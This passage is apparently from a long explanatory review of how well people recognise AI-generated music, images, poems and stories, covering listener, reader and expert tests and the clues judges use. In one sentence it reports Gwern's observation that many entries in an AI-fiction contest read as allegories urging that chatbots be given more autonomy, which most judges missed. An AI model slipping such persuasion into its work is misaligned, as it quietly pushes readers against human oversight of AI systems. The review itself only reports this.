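Some press reports also misdescribed the task. The Independent wrote that 97% failed to pick the human-made music. In such a test, guessing would succeed a third of the time, so a 3% success rate would mean that listeners almost always chose one of the machine's songs, which the survey did not find.

### Random pairs and matched pairs

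*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more informative test, run in June and July 2025. The machine-made songs came from Suno, a commercial service that generates recordings from written requests, and the human-made songs came from independent artists on the music site Jamendo. To avoid picking flattering or unflattering examples themselves, the researchers used Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. These songs were still curated to some extent, since people presumably post the ones they are pleased with.

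Each listener heard four pairs of songs, two from a random set and two from a matched set. For the random set, the team drew five Suno songs and five human songs and paired them at random for each listener. For the matched set, it used software to measure how similar recordings sound and kept ten pairs that shared a genre and scored very high for similarity. A fifth pair tested whether listeners were paying attention, using the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song identified in its first line as not a human song. After dropping people who failed this check or already knew any of the songs, the team had 308 listeners and 1,232 answers.

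Listeners identified the Suno song 53% of the time in random pairs, 66% in matched pairs and 75% in matched pairs with lyrics. These rates count only the 57% of answers in which listeners chose a single song. In the rest, listeners said that both songs were AI-generated (20% of all answers), that neither was (16%) or that they couldn't tell (7%). Figueiredo and colleagues report an overall rate of 60% on this basis, but listeners were right in only 34% of all answers. If everyone who did not choose a single song had guessed at random, the overall rate would have been about 56%.

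They conclude that people cannot distinguish AI songs from human ones in random pairs. But the 53% figure comes from only about 350 answers, so it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 48% to 58%, even if all the answers were independent. The finding that listeners scored well above chance on the matched pairs is better supported.

It is plausible that matching helps. The earlier formula for pairs, Φ(d′ / √2), assumes that a judge's impressions of the two works vary independently. Two songs in the same style share many features that might make either of them seem machine-like, such as a programmed drum beat, and these cancel out when a listener compares them. If r is the correlation between the two impressions, the expected rate is:

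Φ(d′ / √(2(1 − r)))

A correlation of 0.75 halves the divisor. This would raise a rate of 53% only to 56%, but it would raise 58%, the top of the plausible range for random pairs, to 66%. Matching can therefore explain the whole difference only if the random pairs were easier to judge than they appeared.

Differences between the songs may explain the rest. The matched and random sets contained different Suno songs. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* has the same weakness, because it used different pictures in each format. Figueiredo and colleagues describe the effect of matching as causal, but randomising the order of pairs does not remove differences between the songs. The effect has a p-value of 0.0005 if their statistical model leaves out differences in difficulty between pairs, but 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, if it includes them. Playing the same songs in both matched and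 random pairs would settle the question.

### Singing, genre and length

Singing seems to make machine music easier to recognise. Figueiredo and colleagues found that listeners commented on vocals, sound and technical quality more often when they answered correctly than when they answered wrongly. One listener thought a singer sounded robotic and could hear no change between head and chest voice. In 2025, James O'Donnell of *MIT Technology Review* gave colleagues a quiz with AI songs and similar human ones in 12 genres. Their average score was 46%. Longreads' *AI is coming for music too* (2025) quotes his finding that people were wrong more often than not in a few genres, especially instrumental ones.

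*SONICS* (2024) found that people who heard 25-second clips identified 82% of the songs from Suno 3.5 as machine-made, but only 23% of those from Udio 32, a rival service's model. Suno's voices often sounded synthetic or mechanical, while Udio could produce several voices and higher notes. Response bias would affect both generators alike, so it cannot explain the 59-point gap.

The evidence on length is weaker. *SONICS* used 25-second clips because very short ones put people at a disadvantage. Longer clips don't necessarily help, since it is hard to notice how distant parts of a song relate. Listeners in Figueiredo and colleagues' test could hear songs of up to four minutes and spent about three minutes on each pair. Those who took longer were right slightly more often, but the effect was not quite statistically significant.

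*Art-ificial Intelligence?* (Koenfucius, 2026) describes an online test of classical music from October 2026. A composer who posts as aug5thmusic offered sixteen one-minute baroque-style pieces, some original compositions and the rest by recent AI systems. Participants guessed who made each piece, said how confident they were, rated it and said whether they recognised it. The design is good because the organiser can set aside pieces that people already know and use the confidence ratings to check the assumptions behind d′. Koenfucius, a music lover but not an expert, took part, found many pieces unimpressive and mostly answered "AI-made" with low confidence. If many participants answered this way, the results will need separate rates for human and machine music.

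### Are pictures easier than music?

Converting the rates to d′ makes tests of single works comparable with tests of pairs. The values are approximate, and those for songs cover only the answers that picked one song of the pair.

| Test | Right answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits, 2025–26 | 86% on human, 85% on machine | 2.1 |
| Curated Midjourney images, 2025 | 54% overall | 0.2 |
| Works shown to art students, 2026 | 70% on human, 50% on machine | 0.5 |
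| "Real or Not" quiz, 2024 | 59% on human, 63% on machine | 0.6 |
| AI Art Turing Test, 2024 | 61% on human, 60% on machine | 0.5 |
| Suno songs, random pairs, 2025 | 53% of pairs | 0.1 |
| Suno songs, matched pairs, 2025 | 66% of pairs | 0.6 |

Neither pictures nor music is clearly easier to recognise as machine-made. Results vary far more among the picture tests than between a typical picture test and the matched songs. Several values fall near 0.5, but they depend on which images the testers chose, so 0.5 is not a constant of human perception. Alexander could have raised his value by keeping images with misshapen hands, and Pavão could have raised his by choosing Midjourney images at random.

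A viewer can return to any part of a picture, and Kellogg Insight's *Are we any good at spotting AI fakes* reports that accuracy with photographs varied with how long people looked. Pavão's participants took only 7.3 seconds per image on average. An artist who tried an early version of Alexander's test studied a machine-made picture of an ancient gate and noticed that its ornaments didn't look like anything, even a worn-down version of something. A listener, however, has to remember a passage to compare it with a later one, so a structural fault in a song is easier to miss than one in a pictured building.

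Listeners seem to rely on the sound of the recording. Lerch and colleagues warn that inexperienced listeners may confuse artistic quality with audio quality. Suno makes its own recordings, so a robotic voice can reveal that a song is machine-made however good the composition is, much as misshapen hands can reveal that a painting is. A high recognition rate in either art can therefore reflect flaws in execution that the next version of the generator may remove.

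### What newer generators have changed

Image generators have improved quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows pictures from four of them, from DALL-E 2 in 2022 to Google's Nano Banana Pro in late 2025, all given the same request for a person explaining a diagram of cell division. The later pictures are much more realistic. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) discusses even newer models, including GPT-Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. None of the large picture tests described here used these newer models.

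This makes the 2024 results poor estimates of how people would do now. By the time they published, Roca and colleagues already expected their results to overstate people's ability. Alexander's result may be less outdated because he removed pictures with garbled text and deformed hands. Newer generators make those mistakes much less often, so his selection may resemble ordinary output today more closely than it did in 2024. In music, the 82% figure is for Suno's version 3.5, which the company has since replaced.

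But comparing old tests with new ones cannot show how much recognition has declined. The portrait study used newer generators than "Real or Not" but found a much higher rate, because it also differed in subject and selection. Differences within one test, such as the 8.5 points between Imagen 3 and ChatGPT-4o or the gap between Suno and Udio, are more reliable because the same pool of judges saw or heard both systems' work under the same conditions. Researchers could measure the change directly by showing people the output of several versions of one system, made from the same requests and mixed with human work.

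## How well do readers recognise machine-written poems and stories?

Readers of a printed poem have only the writing to go by, without clues such as the misshapen hands in a generated image or a robotic voice. With poems and very short stories, they usually identify the author correctly as human or machine about half of the time, and sometimes less often. Few researchers have tested anything longer.

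### Hand-picked and random poems

*Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020), an early experiment, shows how much curation can change the result. The researchers gave the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Angelou and Hermann Hesse to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it produced several continuations of each. One group of readers saw the continuations that the researchers judged best, while another saw continuations drawn at random from the same outputs. Each reader judged ten pairs, each with one professional poem and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 for a right answer.

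Readers were right about 65.5% of the pairs with random poems but only 53.7% of those with hand-picked ones. Hand-picking reduced sensitivity (d′) from about 0.56 to 0.13. The paper concludes that people cannot reliably recognise the hand-picked poems, but that group had only 96 readers, so the true rate could be as high as 58%. The subtitle's claim that people "cannot differentiate" machine poetry from human poetry is false for the random poems.

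A little selection may be enough to produce such an effect. Suppose that all the variation in readers' impressions came from the poems, and that the selector ranked them as readers would. Choosing the less machine-like of two poems would then shift the average impression by 1/√π (about 0.56) standard deviations, which equals the readers' whole advantage. In practice, some of the variation comes from the readers, and Köbis and Mossink were looking for the best poem, which may not be the most human-looking one. But someone passing off a chatbot's work can easily ask for twenty drafts and choose among them. A test with hand-picked poems therefore measures the editor's selection as well as the model's writing.

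Readers who could name the poets were also right more often, probably because some of them remembered the poems, much as viewers could recognise Klimt's *The Kiss*.

Köbis and Mossink had 30 amateurs write poems in about 11 minutes each, then compared 20 of the poems, drawn at random, with hand-picked ones from a smaller version of GPT-2. Readers could not reliably tell which poem was human, and were right 50.2% of the time. They still preferred the human poem in 57% of comparisons, and in 65% when the human poets were professionals.

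### Famous poets against ChatGPT

By 2024 that preference had reversed, at least among people who seldom read poetry. Porter and Machery compared poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. According to *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, a critique by the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024), they took five lesser-known poems by each poet, asked ChatGPT for short poems in that poet's style, and kept the first five it wrote, regardless of quality. The study had 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by one poet and five imitations, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare*.

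The readers were right 46.6% of the time. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of Czech poetry, cites this figure. It corresponds to a d′ of about −0.17, so readers noticed a difference but tended to misread it. With more than 16,000 judgements, chance cannot explain the result for these hundred poems, but it is less certain that another hundred would give the same result. If judgements of the same poem had a correlation of 0.2, the full set would be equivalent to only about 490 independent judgements, and 46.6% would not differ significantly from 50%.

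In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and emotion. According to a Nature Asia press release, those who knew nothing about the authors rated the machine's poems more favourably.

### Did readers mistake clarity for skill?

Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand. Someone with little interest in poetry can get an image or a mood from them at once, whereas a poem by Eliot may need several readings. Readers also expected to like human poems better, so when they liked a clear poem, they concluded that a person had written it. When they explained their answers, they said that a poem "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems than about ChatGPT's.

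This fits the participants' limited experience with poetry. Davis reports that 90% read poetry a few times a year or less, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they were assigned. However, the readers with more experience did not do measurably better.

In these experiments, some people guessed who wrote the poems and others rated them, so the results cannot show that liking a poem led a reader to call it human. In the Czech study, the same people did both. Marklová and colleagues cut existing poems at a natural break, gave the first part to GPT-4.5 and asked for another stanza, which they used unedited. Each of 126 readers judged 16 stanzas, some by the machine and some by the original poets, but never both continuations of one poem. The readers were right 45.8% of the time. Marklová and colleagues call this chance level, although the confidence interval, 43.3% to 48.3%,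 excludes 50%.

Half of the poems were recent work from a Czech poetry magazine, and half were nonsense verse. Readers correctly judged whether a machine or a poet had written 40.2% of the modern stanzas and 51.4% of the nonsense ones. They also rated how much sense each stanza made on a five-point scale. For modern poetry, the machine's stanzas averaged 2.49 and the poets' 1.61. For nonsense verse, the averages were almost the same, at 1.80 and 1.71. As Porter and Machery's explanation would predict, readers were wrong more often than right only in the genre where the machine's stanzas made noticeably more sense.

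Clarity may not be the only cause, since readers also found the machine's modern stanzas much more serious. The order of the questions also makes the ratings hard to interpret, because readers guessed the author before rating the stanza. On average, they rated their liking at 2.3 for stanzas they had called human and 1.0 for those they had called machine-made. They may have called a stanza human because they liked it, or liked it more because they had decided it was human. Marklová and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data.

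Davis finds the explanation convincing but points out that the choice of poets matters. Most of the ten did not write for a mass audience, and he thinks poets such as Rudyard Kipling, Robert Frost and Dorothy Parker might have been better received. Using them would also be a good test of the explanation, because if readers rely on clarity, they should recognise Kipling as human much more often than Eliot.

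### A rule that does better than the readers

Davis objects to the word "indistinguishable" because a simple rule can separate most of these poems. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It correctly classifies 43 of 49 ChatGPT poems and 44 of 50 human poems. The six human poems it gets wrong are one by Allen Ginsberg and five sonnets by Shakespeare. Davis left out the fiftieth ChatGPT poem, an imitation of Chaucer, because ChatGPT had copied it from the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*.

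These rates give a d′ of about 2.3, compared with the readers' −0.17. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the readers because Davis devised his rule after seeing the poems with their authors' names. He also reports 85% accuracy on an anthology of 702 poems, but people wrote all of them, so this shows only how often the rule mistakes a human poem for a machine-written one. Finding out how many ChatGPT poems the rule identifies would require testing it on new ones.

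Even so, the poems contained plenty of information that readers didn't use. Each reader saw five imitations of the same poet, and all five imitations of Eliot, for example, contain "city" or "cityscape". But nobody told readers which poems belonged together, and someone who believes that real poetry rhymes will take regular rhyme as a sign of a human author. Davis expects that readers would score very high after seeing five labelled examples of each kind, though he doubts the experiment is worth doing. It seems well worth doing, because it would show whether readers can't perceive the difference or just don't know which kind of poem is the machine's.

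Rhyme does not always mark a poem as machine-written. GPT-4.5 added rhymes to Czech free verse, which a well-informed reader could have used as a clue. But the Hebrew poet "Naomi Efron" in *Creating a digital poet* was a version of GPT-4 that could not sustain rhyme and metre even after seven months of coaching, and wrote free verse instead. Recognition can also vary between models within a single form. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) found that readers of Japanese haiku were close to chance with several contemporary models but recognised others moderately well.

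### Eight stories about a demon

The best-known test with fiction is an informal one by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence. In August 2025, he posted *So ... is AI writing any good? .... PART 2!*, a set of eight stories of about 350 words each, all written to the prompt "a demon". ChatGPT 5 wrote four, and Lawrence and three other established fantasy authors, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, wrote the rest. Lawrence suggested a tone or setting for each of ChatGPT's stories and had it use some swearing and dashes so that readers couldn't rely on those as clues.

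In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, Lawrence (2025) reports on a public vote about whether a human or AI wrote each story. The public got three stories right and three wrong, and couldn't decide on two. About 3,000 people voted on the first story's authorship, and 1,129 stayed to rate the last story. Sizeable majorities correctly attributed Lawrence's story to a human and wrongly attributed Wurts's to AI. The AI stories had a higher average rating than the human ones, and one of them came first. One of the four authors who took the test got four out of five guesses wrong and chose two AI stories as the best.

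The published result doesn't establish Lawrence's conclusion that readers did no better than a coin toss. "Three right" means that most voters were right about three stories, which isn't the score of a typical reader. Suppose that 90% of voters were right about each of those three stories, 40% about each of the three that most voters got wrong, and 50% about the other two. The average reader would then be right 61% of the time. Without the votes for each story, nobody can work out the recognition rate. Eight stories are also too few to generalise from.

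The ratings depend on which human writers the machine is compared with. Lawrence says that the authors mostly write long series and that flash fiction, the name for stories this short, is not their forte. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing* argues that only one of the eight stories, a human one, was competently written. If so, the machine outscored good novelists working in an unfamiliar form, which is less impressive than outscoring flash fiction specialists. The ratings also depend on the audience. The University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes a study in which many everyday readers preferred AI stories, while writing experts judged the human ones better.

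### Does a longer text help?

Lawrence chose flash fiction because he wanted a length at which the outcome was in doubt. He had read a whole book by an AI and found that individual pages weren't terrible but the book was awful, because the machine repeated itself and lost track of the plot. He is sure that readers would recognise and prefer the human work if the test used novellas. His opinion is informed, but he did not test it, and models have improved since.

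A longer text gives readers more evidence. If a reader's sensitivity (d′) is 0.2 for each 350-word passage, and the clues in different passages are independent, then d′ for n passages is 0.2 × √n. A story of 16 passages, about 5,600 words, would raise d′ to 0.8 and the share of right answers from 54% to 66%. The actual gain would be smaller, because a writer's habits recur throughout a story and its clues are therefore not independent. But a long story can also contain mistakes that no single passage shows, such as a character who knows something too early.

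More evidence only helps readers who interpret it correctly. If they take clarity as a sign of a human author, and the machine writes more clearly on every page, each page makes them more confident of the wrong answer. With a d′ of −0.2 per passage, the share of right answers falls from 46% to 34% in the same calculation.

Some results with stories of 1,300 to 1,800 words suggest that readers can fail to tell machine-written stories from human ones. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 69 translators tried to tell two ChatGPT-4o stories from one by the Italian author Alberto Moravia. Almost as many misidentified all three as identified all three correctly. Judging by its headline, dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports a similar result from another study.

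Farrell then gave the same three stories to 20 volunteers at a public library, without mentioning AI, and asked how much they liked each one. The 18 who rated all three gave Moravia's story an average of 6.83 out of 10 and the machine's stories 7.33 and 7.42. These differences are small enough to be chance, and one story cannot represent Moravia. A ChatGPT story reminded one reader of Cesare Pavese, and Moravia's reminded another of the English novelist Nick Hornby, but the readers were not trying to identify the author. The experiment suggests only that a machine's story of this length can please ordinary readers.

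There seems to be no published test of whether readers can identify the author of a whole chapter or novel, although machine-written books are on sale. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) report that detection software flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after a check flagged about 78% of it. Some customers also accuse books of being machine-written, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, does not determine whether they are right.

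### Plots that a short test leaves out

Russell and colleagues provide the best evidence of what longer machine stories are like, though software judged the stories. They used a model to work out a premise for each of 10,272 published short stories, then had five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write stories from the same premises. With the originals, this made 61,608 stories averaging nearly 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, answered 304 questions about each story, mostly about plot, characters and the order of events.

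| What the story does | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Has the narrator comment on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Resolves the plot through the main character's choices | 46% | 69% |
| Shows emotion mainly through bodily sensations | 38% | 81% |
| Names specific texts or authors | 47% | 24% |

Human stories also jump about more in time and have more morally ambiguous heroes. A classifier that used only such narrative features, not style, scored 93.2% on a measure that penalises both missing machine stories and wrongly labelling human stories as machine-written. Editing clichés and overwritten prose out of a sample of machine stories barely reduced the classifier's success. Three programs trained on the text of the stories scored over 99%, but a ready-made detector without that training scored only 56%.

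Many of these differences cannot appear in 350 words. Readers don't expect a subplot in flash fiction, and there is little room for a flashback, so a tidy plot in which one event leads to the next looks normal. A short text also leaves few chances for contradiction, although some of Lawrence's commenters noticed one in one of ChatGPT's demon stories. Mr Penrose mentions that his copy of *Pride and Prejudice* is on the shelf by the window, but two paragraphs later he produces it only "by the grace of improbability".

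Short tests can also hide where the ideas came from. GPT-2 and GPT-4.5 continued poems that a person had begun, so the poet had already set the subject and mood. Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?* describes a quiz in which an AI chose strong existing passages and then wrote its own versions. A reader who mistakes one of the AI's versions for human work may be responding partly to the human author's ideas.

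### Why one story cannot show sameness

The five models came from different companies, yet their stories resembled one another. Russell and colleagues treated each story's answers as a point in space and found that any two models' averages were closer together than any model's average was to the human one. Human stories also varied more, lying about a fifth farther from their own average than machine stories did from theirs.

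Their finding that the human stories were rarer is less convincing. They measured a story's rarity by its distance from the 25 most similar stories, and the human version was the rarest of the six for 58% of premises. But the collection had five machine stories for every human one, so machine stories had more stories of their own kind to resemble. The human stories also came from published anthologies, whose editors had already chosen them, while the machine stories were unselected. And thousands of stories by many authors should vary more than thousands by one model. A fairer comparison would be between one model and one prolific author, since authors repeat themselves too.

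A reader with a single story cannot see any of this. Take the habit of showing emotion through tight chests and cold sweats. If human and machine stories are equally likely beforehand, finding this habit in one story makes a machine author about twice as likely as a human one (81 / 38 ≈ 2.1). Finding it in eight out of ten stories by the same unknown author is much stronger evidence:

(0.81 / 0.38)⁸ × (0.19 / 0.62)² ≈ 40

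The odds are now 40 to 1 if each story is independent of the others. Assuming independence overstates the evidence, because a human author who likes to describe cold sweats will do so repeatedly. But a reader with ten stories can at least notice the repetition.

Organisers sometimes remove repetition before readers see anything. For the Hebrew test, the team had its digital poet write 30 poems and kept 18, partly to remove near-duplicates and cover more subjects. Lawrence varied the tone and setting in his instructions to ChatGPT, but two of its four demons still begin by asking for a hot drink, one coffee and the other tea. This could be a coincidence, and the only way to find out would be to generate many more demons, perhaps another hundred.

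Judges may miss a pattern in machine-written fiction even after reading several stories. After a 2026 contest for AI-written fiction, the online writer Gwern noticed that many of the entries could be read as allegories about chatbots, usually about how powerless they are and why people should give them more autonomy. According to Gwern's comments, quoted by the user networked in the Hacker News discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, most of the judges did not notice this while reading the semi-finalists. Whether a story is an allegory depends partly on the reader, so Gwern may have found more allegories than the stories contain.

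## Which judges are reliably accurate?

General audiences often do little better than guessing, but a group with a poor average can still include a few judges who are nearly always right. Their accuracy might come from skill in the art, familiarity with what machines produce, or training in telling human work from machine work. Most studies mix at least two of these, so it is hard to say how much each one helps.

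### Artists

The largest comparison of artists with other people as judges is now dated, because it used image generators from early 2024. In *Organic or Diffused*, Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024) collected 280 works by 53 artists in seven styles, from anime to watercolour. They captioned a sample of the works and gave the captions to five generators, which produced 350 pictures on matching subjects. They cropped out signatures, which would have identified the human works. Each judge saw 20 images, one at a time. The researchers excluded "not sure" answers and any image that a judge had seen before.

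The judges were 177 crowdworkers, 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media, and 13 professional artists the team knew had experience identifying machine-made images. The team also ran the images through Hive, a commercial detection program.

| Judge | Machine works recognised | Human works called machine-made | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 59.3% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
| Professional artists | 74.6% | 23.5% | 1.4 |
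| Experienced professional artists | 85.4% | 20.8% | 1.9 |
| Hive | 96.8% | 0% | undefined |

The professional artists did much better than the crowdworkers, but skill may not be the only reason. The artists volunteered, presumably because they cared about the subject, and they spent longer on the images. The 13 experienced artists had both skill and familiarity, and their results come from at most 260 judgements.

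The artists' advantage also depended on the style. They were right about 82% of cartoons, 19 percentage points more than the crowdworkers. For oil and acrylic paintings, they were right only 66% of the time, nine points more than the crowdworkers.

Later tests found a smaller advantage or none. Chen and colleagues report that in the AI Art Turing Test, self-described art experts were right 66.9% of the time and people with no familiarity with art 59.0%. Scott Alexander had left out pictures with obvious flaws, which may have removed some of the details experts look for. Huang and colleagues sorted their 356 judges into three groups by art education. Only the group with some background in art did better than chance, so accuracy did not rise steadily with education. Most judges also got two of the six pairs the wrong way round. Six pairs are too few to overturn the 2024 result, but no one seems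 to have repeated it with professional artists and the generators of 2026.

### Musicians

No equivalent study seems to have compared professional musicians, other listeners and software on the same songs. The nearest evidence comes from Figueiredo and colleagues, who asked the listeners in their test of Suno songs about their musical background. The odds of a right answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for over ten years as for those with less than a year's experience. A difference that size would raise a 60% chance of being right to about 84%. The odds were also about 2.4 times as high for listeners who knew about AI music services as for those who didn't.

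Formal musical education did not help. People with five to ten years of it appeared to do worse, but the effect disappeared when the researchers left playing experience out of their statistical model. The two are so closely related that the model could not separate their effects well, which also weakens the figure for playing experience. People who play for ten years may also differ from others in other ways. Still, it is plausible that practice teaches people what a real voice or guitar can do, whereas a course in music history might not.

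### Writers

The main study of trained writers as judges asked them which text was better, not who wrote it, so it did not directly test whether they can recognise machine prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025; revised March 2026) had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes compete with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The writers then judged pairs of excerpts, though never their own, and so did 516 college-educated general readers.

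At first the models had only instructions and a few examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the 50 authors, training it further on all of an author's books. The table gives the odds ratios, where values above 1 favour the machine, and the share of choices each ratio implies.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, match to the author's style | 0.16 (AI chosen 29%) | 8.16 (AI chosen 74%) |
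| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, match to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they are. They divide the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two options, the second figure is the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. If p is the share of choices that went to the machine:

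odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that trained writers chose the machine's excerpt a little under three times as often as the human one, not eight times. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), gives somewhat stronger figures for the trained writers, who preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before the model was fine-tuned and the machine's in 62% afterwards.

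Fine-tuning also made the excerpts much harder for software to detect. Pangram, a commercial detector, identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, identified 91% of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones.

Nobody asked the trained writers to guess who wrote each excerpt, but their preferences suggest that they noticed some of the features Pangram detects. The more machine-like Pangram rated a prompted excerpt, the less they liked it. This link was much weaker among general readers. In an interview with the University of Michigan, Dhillon said that the trained writers disliked over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and unearned smoothness. Fine-tuning removed most of these traits. After learning which excerpts were AI-generated, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently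 tell good AI writing from human writing.

The human excerpts were imitations too, so a win for the machine shows that it imitated Atwood better than a young writer did, not that it wrote better than Atwood. Dhillon says the fine-tuned model still struggled to match the voice of Tony Tulathimutte, who has written few books and uses internet slang and abrupt changes of tone.

Asano and Bastos (2026) also measured preference in *How Creative is AI writing?* They recruited 58 readers through creative writing and related fields in Japan, although only 62% reported actively writing or studying literature. Each ranked four endings for 25 stories whose first halves were by human authors. On a scale where random ranking would average 137.5 points, ChatGPT-4's endings scored 130.7 with no special instructions and 134.6 with detailed ones. The original endings scored 139.6, and endings that the author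 and ChatGPT-4 produced together scored 145.0. Only the gap between the highest and lowest scores was clearly larger than chance would produce.

Seven of these readers later discussed in two groups whether they could tell which endings were the machine's. The first group said they could not tell with any certainty, and one member of the second said it was possible about half the time. These are impressions, not measured rates, but they give no reason to think that a background in writing is enough to recognise machine fiction.

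### Frequent users of language models

Judges familiar with machine output have been the most accurate, though they were tested on articles, not stories or poems. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested readers on non-fiction articles from publications such as *National Geographic* and the *New York Times*, mixed with machine-written articles on the same topics. On the first 60 articles, four people who never used language models, or did not use them for writing, recognised 57% of the machine-written articles but also called about 52% of the human ones machine-written. Five people who often used the models for writing recognised 93% of the machine-written articles and mislabelled about 3% of the human ones.

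The five then judged 240 more articles, including some that the researchers had tried to disguise. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300, an article by OpenAI's o1-pro about a possible hidden planet.

The study shows that some frequent users of language models are extremely accurate, but not how common they are. The first of the five judges stood out in a pilot test. The researchers then tried ten more freelancers who often used language models and had worked as writers or editors, and kept the four who passed a qualifying test. The last stage of that test was the first batch of 60 articles, so selection partly explains the scores on that batch. The five were still right about 239 of the 240 articles in the later batches, which were not used to select them. Since all five worked with language for a living, the study also can't separate familiarity with language models from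 skill with language.

Voting accounts for part of the success. If five judges decide independently and each is right 85% of the time, the majority will be right 97% of the time. Voting helps weaker judges much less, raising accuracy from 60% only to 68%, and if each judge is right less than half the time, the majority will be right even less often. These gains depend on the judges making different mistakes. In the last batch, one of the five missed every machine-written article, but the vote was right about all 60 because the other four relied on other clues.

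The only test of this kind with fiction was part of the pilot. Five readers judged 30 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 30 by a language model. Four of them recognised 62.5% of the machine's stories on average, and the fifth, who later joined the expert group, recognised 96.7%. The paper's table also gives this fifth reader a false-alarm rate of 93.3%, which would mean they called nearly everything machine-written. This does not fit the paper's description of the results, and the column may instead show how many human stories each reader got right. The human stories also contained slang, abbreviations and passages in capitals, which the model was not told to imitate. So it is still unknown whether frequent users can recognise polished fiction, and there seems to be no comparable test with poetry.

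Seeing a lot of machine text is probably not enough to make someone an accurate judge. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) cites research in which people's use of smartphones and social media did not predict how well they recognised machine text, although their ability to reason about new problems did. More exposure to a mixture of human and machine writing may even make the machine writing seem more human. The people in Russell and colleagues' study knew which texts came from a model because they had requested them, so they could learn what to look for.

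Knowing the subject may also help. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) found in *Can Humans Tell?* that 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish news articles written by humans from those written by six language models, but people who reported expertise in the subject were more accurate. The correlation was 0.35, so reported expertise accounted for about 12% of the variation in accuracy.

### Which clues work, and for how long?

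The experienced artists in Ha and colleagues' study looked for things that a real medium does not allow. One machine picture of an animal had white quills over a dark background, which a painter cannot do in watercolour because the paint is transparent. In a supposed oil painting, a perfectly round, clean moon did not match the messy brushwork around it. One machine sketch had lines that looked like neither pencil nor charcoal.

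These clues require knowledge that most viewers don't have, but they can mislead the artists who have it. In a human painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of place, and the experts took the artist's mistake as a sign of a machine.

The expert readers in Russell and colleagues' study mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and punctuation in 25%. They knew specific words that models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", whereas inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. Inexperienced readers also expected people to write more correctly than machines, when the opposite is true. No single clue was conclusive. When the experts mistook human writing for a machine's, 31% of their explanations cited vocabulary, usually because the author had used one of the words that models overuse.

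Only one of the five experts noticed that the models tended to reuse the same names for invented people. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. This clue was no longer useful by the end of the study, because o1-pro tended to use the names of real people.

A clue can stop being reliable when a new model is released. Another of the five experts relied on slang and contractions as signs of a human author, and recognised between 87% and 100% of the machine's articles in the first three batches. OpenAI released o1 during the study, and this reader's rate fell to 17% on articles by o1-pro, which used contractions freely. The rate fell to zero after the researchers gave o1-pro a guide to the clues the experts had described and told it to avoid them. Similarly, the experienced artists in Ha and colleagues' study recognised 96% of images from Stable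 Diffusion XL but only 65% of those from Adobe Firefly, which was newer and less familiar.

Even the em dash, perhaps the most famous sign of machine writing, has become less useful. In *StoryScope*, Russell and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 uses it much less than earlier models did. They expect plot habits to last longer, because removing a tidy ending takes more work than replacing a word. Ha and colleagues make a similar prediction about errors in the use of paint. Both predictions are reasonable, but nobody seems to have checked whether judges who rely on these clues remain accurate as models improve.

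### Does short training help?

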